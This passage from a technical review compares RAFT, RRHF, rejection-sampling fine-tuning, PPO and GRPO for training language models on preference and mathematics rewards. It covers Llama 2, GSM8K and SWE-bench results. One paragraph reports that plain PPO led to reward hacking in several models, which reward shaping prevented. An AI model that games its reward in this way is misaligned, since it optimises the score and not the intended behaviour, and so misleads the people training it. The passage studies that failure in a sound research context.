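| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

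RRHF improved all four models, including the two trained on dataset pairs, so its failure in Xu and colleagues' test may have been due as much to the HH answers as to the method. It still did worse than DPO every time, but it had only two answers per prompt here, while Yuan and colleagues had used six.

SimPO borrows a good deal from RRHF, or at least arrives at the same place. Both score an answer by p, its average log-probability per token, and neither needs a reference model. With p_w for the better answer and p_l for the worse one, SimPO's loss is

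−log σ(βp_w − βp_l − γ)

Here σ is again the logistic function, β is a scaling factor and γ is a margin by which the better answer should lead. RRHF has no margin and adds an SFT loss on the best answer.

Averaging over length mattered more than the margin. Without it, SimPO's score on Mistral-Base fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting the margin to zero lowered the score only to 16.8. This gives some support to RRHF's design, which used a length-averaged score from the beginning. But Meng and colleagues left PPO for future work, so their results don't show whether RRHF matches it.

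### Llama 2 used both

Meta trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) with both rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is essentially RAFT, and PPO. Its developers used only rejection sampling until the fourth version. After that, they ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model before sampling again.

The report contrasts the breadth of rejection sampling, which explores many answers to each prompt, with the depth of PPO, which draws one answer at a time but from a policy that has just been updated. This difference is less clear when rejection sampling runs for several rounds, as it did at Meta and does in RAFT.

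With rejection sampling alone, the third version of Llama 2 scored higher than ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. Those reward models may be biased toward the model that trained on them, and Llama 2's lead was smaller when Meta used GPT-4 as the judge.

The third version had also become worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the version just before it. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed much of the problem, although the report gives no figures. RAFT also trains each round only on fresh samples, so it could plausibly lose skills in the same way.

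Only the largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, which is easy to do when sampling and training are separate steps. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta still used a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for fine-tuning data.

### What has come since

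Searches found no 2025 or 2026 papers that test RAFT or RRHF against PPO on learned preference rewards. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), which compares PPO with best-of-n sampling on Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-n answers beat the reference 58.3% of the time on TL;DR and 49.0% on HH, against 57.3% and 45.5% for PPO. A round of RAFT trains the model to imitate best-of-n sampling, so these results are encouraging for RAFT, but they don't show how much of the benefit the trained model would keep.

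Newer work confirms that PPO is easy to get wrong. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), plain PPO on HH led to reward hacking with three of four base models, and with Gemma2-9B the win rate fell to zero. Reshaping the reward prevented this. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PPO could collapse at low numerical precision because the value model no longer fitted the rewards accurately, so its PPO runs used 32-bit numbers. Dong and colleagues had trained in 16-bit precision, which may also have weakened their PPO baseline. RAFT can't fail in this way because it has no value model.

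Researchers are still proposing methods close to SFT as replacements for PPO. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) weights training examples by their reward, and this method beat DPO on HH with nearly all the Llama models tested. RAFT itself now appears mostly in research on reasoning, including *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026).

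## Does the claim hold when answers can be checked automatically?

RAFT roughly matched PPO on mathematics problems in a 2025 comparison. However, three studies found that RAFT or a simpler version of it did worse than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also omits PPO's value model. GRPO's lead was small when the models trained on a steady supply of new problems, but was about ten points in a study that used 100 problems or fewer and sampled the answers only once.

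### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution and usually gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This removes the reward model, so friendly but empty text no longer gets rewarded. But because the program checks only the final answer, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number still gets full reward.

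*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which spread widely after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with it. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and uses it in PPO's clipped update. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

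### What RAFT does with rewards of 0 and 1

With these rewards, RAFT is almost the same as REINFORCE without a baseline. For n answers to a prompt, REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Wrong answers have r = 0, so their terms are zero. The remaining terms give the same update as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, except that fine-tuning divides by the number of correct answers instead of n. This changes the size of the step for a prompt but not its direction.

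The size still matters when training combines many prompts. If RAFT keeps every correct answer, easy prompts supply most of the training data. If it keeps one per prompt, hard prompts count for more. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that REINFORCE maximizes p, the chance of a correct answer, while rejection sampling maximizes something close to log p and GRPO something close to arcsin √p. The slopes of these functions give the weight of a prompt relative to REINFORCE:

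| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

The weight of 10 holds only if sampling always finds a correct answer. With four samples, a prompt with p = 0.1 yields no correct answer 66% of the time, which lowers its weight to 3.4.

RAFT and GRPO also differ in what they do with failures. With unlimited samples and very small steps, using the failures wouldn't change the direction of a prompt's update, because a baseline doesn't change REINFORCE's average update. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) derives this result, then examines small groups, where it no longer holds.

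Suppose a model restates the question in half of its answers, with no effect on whether they are correct. In a group of eight, three of the four correct answers and three of the four wrong ones happen to restate it. RAFT trains only on the correct answers, so it pushes the rate of restating from 50% toward 75%. In GRPO, the effects of the correct and wrong answers on this habit cancel out, so the rate stays at 50%. RAFT's chance errors can make a habit more or less common, but over many rounds they can eliminate some ways of answering, which the model then can't relearn from its own samples.

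### RAFT against PPO and GRPO on mathematics

Xiong, Yao and colleagues ran the main comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Dong and Xiong, who are listed first and second on the RAFT paper, worked on it. The team trained two models on problems from a pool of about 860,000. Each round used 1,024 prompts, with four answers to each, and the team tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers to each problem.

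| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT matched PPO on Qwen and was one point behind on Llama. This supports the 2023 claim better than the original experiments did, since PPO was properly tuned here. But GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 and 2.5 points.

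RAFT++ closes most of that gap by adding importance sampling and clipping, both taken from PPO. The model is updated several times on each round's answers, so after the first update it is training on text from a slightly older version of itself. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each token by PPO's probability ratio ρ.

Clipping was essential, because RAFT with importance sampling alone did worse than plain RAFT. A token that has become twice as likely gets an update twice as large, which makes it even more likely, and clipping stops this. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that clipping made little difference in RLHF, where it rarely took effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the few times it does take effect are when an update would otherwise be far too large.

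RAFT++ is therefore close to GRPO trained only on correct answers. It is less simple than RAFT, but it still needs no value model.

### Why RAFT starts fast and then slows down

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO on both models. When entropy is low, the four answers to a prompt are nearly the same, so RAFT++ has few alternatives to choose from.

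A further experiment on Llama raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy stayed steadier, and RAFT++ did better later in training. This supports the explanation that falling entropy had held RAFT++ back, because the modified version still trained only on correct answers.

Two other studies separated the effects of good and bad answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more reduced entropy more than any other setting tested, while training only on those with advantages of zero or less kept entropy high. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Training on correct answers alone raised pass@1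 but lowered pass@k at larger k. Training on wrong answers alone improved pass@k at every k up to 256 and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

A model can learn a surprising amount from failures alone, because lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of all the others. If the model already solves many problems, the freed probability will often go to a correct answer. The method would presumably do much worse with a model that was weak at mathematics.

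Learning from wrong answers doesn't require the usual reinforcement learning methods. *NFT* (2025) extends supervised fine-tuning to wrong answers, and its update is the same as GRPO's when the answers come from the current policy. RRHF's ranking loss would use wrong answers too, but none of the comparisons in this section included RRHF.

RAFT can also fail outright with a weak model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (March 2026). These are the accuracies on GSM8K's test problems:

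| Model | Before | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.5 | 14.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

RAFT improved the two larger models, though less than GRPO did. On the smallest model, both reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps. A version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers also collapsed, so Carrino and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of negative feedback.

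The reward may have contributed. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and this version of RAFT trained on the highest-scoring of eight answers to each prompt. If all eight were wrong, it could train on a wrong answer in the right format. Keeping only correct answers, as Xiong and colleagues did, would have avoided this.

### Prompts with no correct answer

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, REINFORCE did worse than plain RAFT on Llama, even though it also trained on wrong answers. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, so REINFORCE made those answers less likely. When all four answers to a prompt were wrong, it penalized each one at full strength, with no correct answer to learn from.

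Dropping prompts with only incorrect answers gave REINFORCE its largest improvement. Dropping prompts with only correct answers did little by itself, but dropping both kinds gave slightly better results and steadier entropy. Xiong and colleagues call this version Reinforce-Rej. It scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, level with GRPO. Also dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

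*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning: from Rejection Sampling to Reinforce* concludes that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it skips prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong. RAFT skips them too, because it trains only on correct answers. That would explain how RAFT can compete with methods that use more of the data.

Another test casts some doubt on the idea that skipping prompts with only wrong answers explains the result. Subtracting the average reward of each prompt's answers also gives these prompts a weight of zero, yet this change alone didn't improve REINFORCE's reward. Something besides the skipped prompts must have mattered, perhaps the size of the updates.

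### A controlled test with few prompts

GRPO skips prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, so in effect it chooses problems of middling difficulty. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested whether RFT would do as well as GRPO if it trained on the same prompts. The study used automatically generated counting problems. One of them takes the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, squares them, reverses the digits of each square and asks for the median.

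Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 easy prompts, on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and on a curated set of 73. The curated set contained the mixed prompts that the base model had answered correctly one to seven times out of eight. RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune RFT but ran GRPO with a single, untuned recipe.

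The base model solved 67.3% of the 300 test problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

| Training prompts | One-round RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

One-round RFT barely changed the base model's accuracy. Curating the prompts didn't help RFT, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would close most of the gap with GRPO.

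Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion for the comparison on curated prompts before training began, but added the comparisons on easy and mixed prompts after seeing the test results. The later comparisons are still useful because both methods sampled 19,200 answers in them, whereas RFT sampled only 14,016 on the curated prompts.

Much of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in RFT's mixed training set came from hard prompts. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have helped, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

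RFT raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Formatting may explain this gain, because a GRPO control run that gave reward only for stating a final answer reached 60.3% on the same measure, although its greedy accuracy fell to 63.7%.

GRPO made the model much more reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but it didn't make new problems solvable. Given 64 attempts, the base model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and no trained model did better.

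RFT's answers were longer and hit the length limit more often, and answers that were cut off counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT answer were counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points on the test problems. On a separate set of harder problems, GRPO's answers hit the limit too often for a fair comparison.

RFT's savings in computation depended on how much tuning it needed. On the mixed prompts, its final training runs took 7.0 GPU-hours, not counting the initial sampling, while GRPO's took 27.1. With tuning runs and evaluation included, RFT took 31.0 GPU-hours and GRPO took 32.0.

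### Why the studies disagree

Chaudhry's one-round RFT lacks the resampling that defines RAFT. To measure its effect, Chaudhry ran three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling new answers from the updated model in the second and third. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points.

The three-round version was also added after the test results were known, and its gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points that a score could change when the same model ran on a different machine. It also trained on more answers and took more steps. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of everything else GRPO did differently, including learning from failures, resampling 300 times instead of three, and using a higher learning rate.

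Xiong and colleagues' RAFT sampled new answers in every round and had far more problems to work with. Five of its rounds used more answers than Chaudhry's whole GRPO run. The tasks and models also differed, so the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed. Chaudhry makes the same point and doesn't claim to contradict the earlier result.

An older experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that both resampling and learning from failed answers matter. RFT with answers from the current policy clearly beat RFT with answers from the starting model on two benchmarks, and GRPO beat both. The missing test would run RFT on Chaudhry's problems with new samples at every step. If RFT still fell well short of GRPO, infrequent resampling could not be the main explanation for the gap.

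For now, RAFT looks like a reasonable choice when new problems are plentiful and the model already solves a fair share of them. The evidence favors GRPO when there are a hundred problems and a single round of sampling.

### Getting more out of the samples

RAFT normally draws the same number of answers for every prompt, which gives it many correct answers to easy prompts and few to hard ones. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, propose GVM-RAFT, which divides a fixed number of samples more usefully. It first draws a few answers per prompt to estimate p, the share that are correct, and G, the typical size of the update from a correct answer. The number of further samples for the prompt is then proportional to

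G / √(p + α/p)

with α = 0.001. Without the α term, this is the allocation that minimizes a bound on the noise in the update. The extra term keeps the method from spending most of its samples on prompts that are hopeless or have a wrong answer key. For equal G, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets 2.9 times as many samples as one with p = 0.9, but a prompt with p = 0.001 gets slightly fewer than the easy one.

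With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new allocation raised RAFT++'s average over five benchmarks from 36.4 to 39.6, above ordinary GRPO's 38.1. It also raised GRPO's average, to 40.4. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RAFT++ and GRPO both averaged 49.1 before the change, and RAFT++'s score stayed the same after it. Yao and colleagues found that training converged two to four times faster on the smaller model, measured in update steps rather than computing time.

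Another solution is to train on the useful parts of failed attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that fix software bugs over many steps, where one mistake can spoil an otherwise sensible run. A separate language model marked the harmful steps in each failed run. The agent still saw those steps as context but was not trained to produce them, so that it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

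They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs (RFT) | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps skipped | 32.2% |

RFT scored 2.4 points higher than training on everything, and step-level filtering scored 3.7 points higher. The 1.3-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The marking model identified only 28% of the harmful steps in a check against human labels, so better marking might help further. However, the runs came from a stronger teacher model, and the study had no reinforcement learning baseline. It shows that RFT wastes data, but it doesn't establish whether step-level filtering would let RAFT match GRPO.

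### RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning

Developers can also use both methods in turn. Tencent first used GRPO to improve the reasoning of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision and language model for robots and other physical agents. The model then generated four answers to each question in a large set. Tencent kept the answers with correct results and sound reasoning, favoring questions on which the four answers agreed, and collected about a million examples.

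The developers went back to the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on the new examples and ordinary question-and-answer data. They didn't continue training the model that had written the examples because the first GRPO stage had left it with a narrow range of behavior. They then used a second GRPO stage to train two specialists, one for tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and one for tasks with mostly right-or-wrong answers, and merged their weights to produce the final model.

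RFT here passes on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, in a form that mixes easily with other training data. The final model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 57.2 for a smaller predecessor, but its architecture and data had also changed, so the scores don't measure how much the RFT stage contributed.
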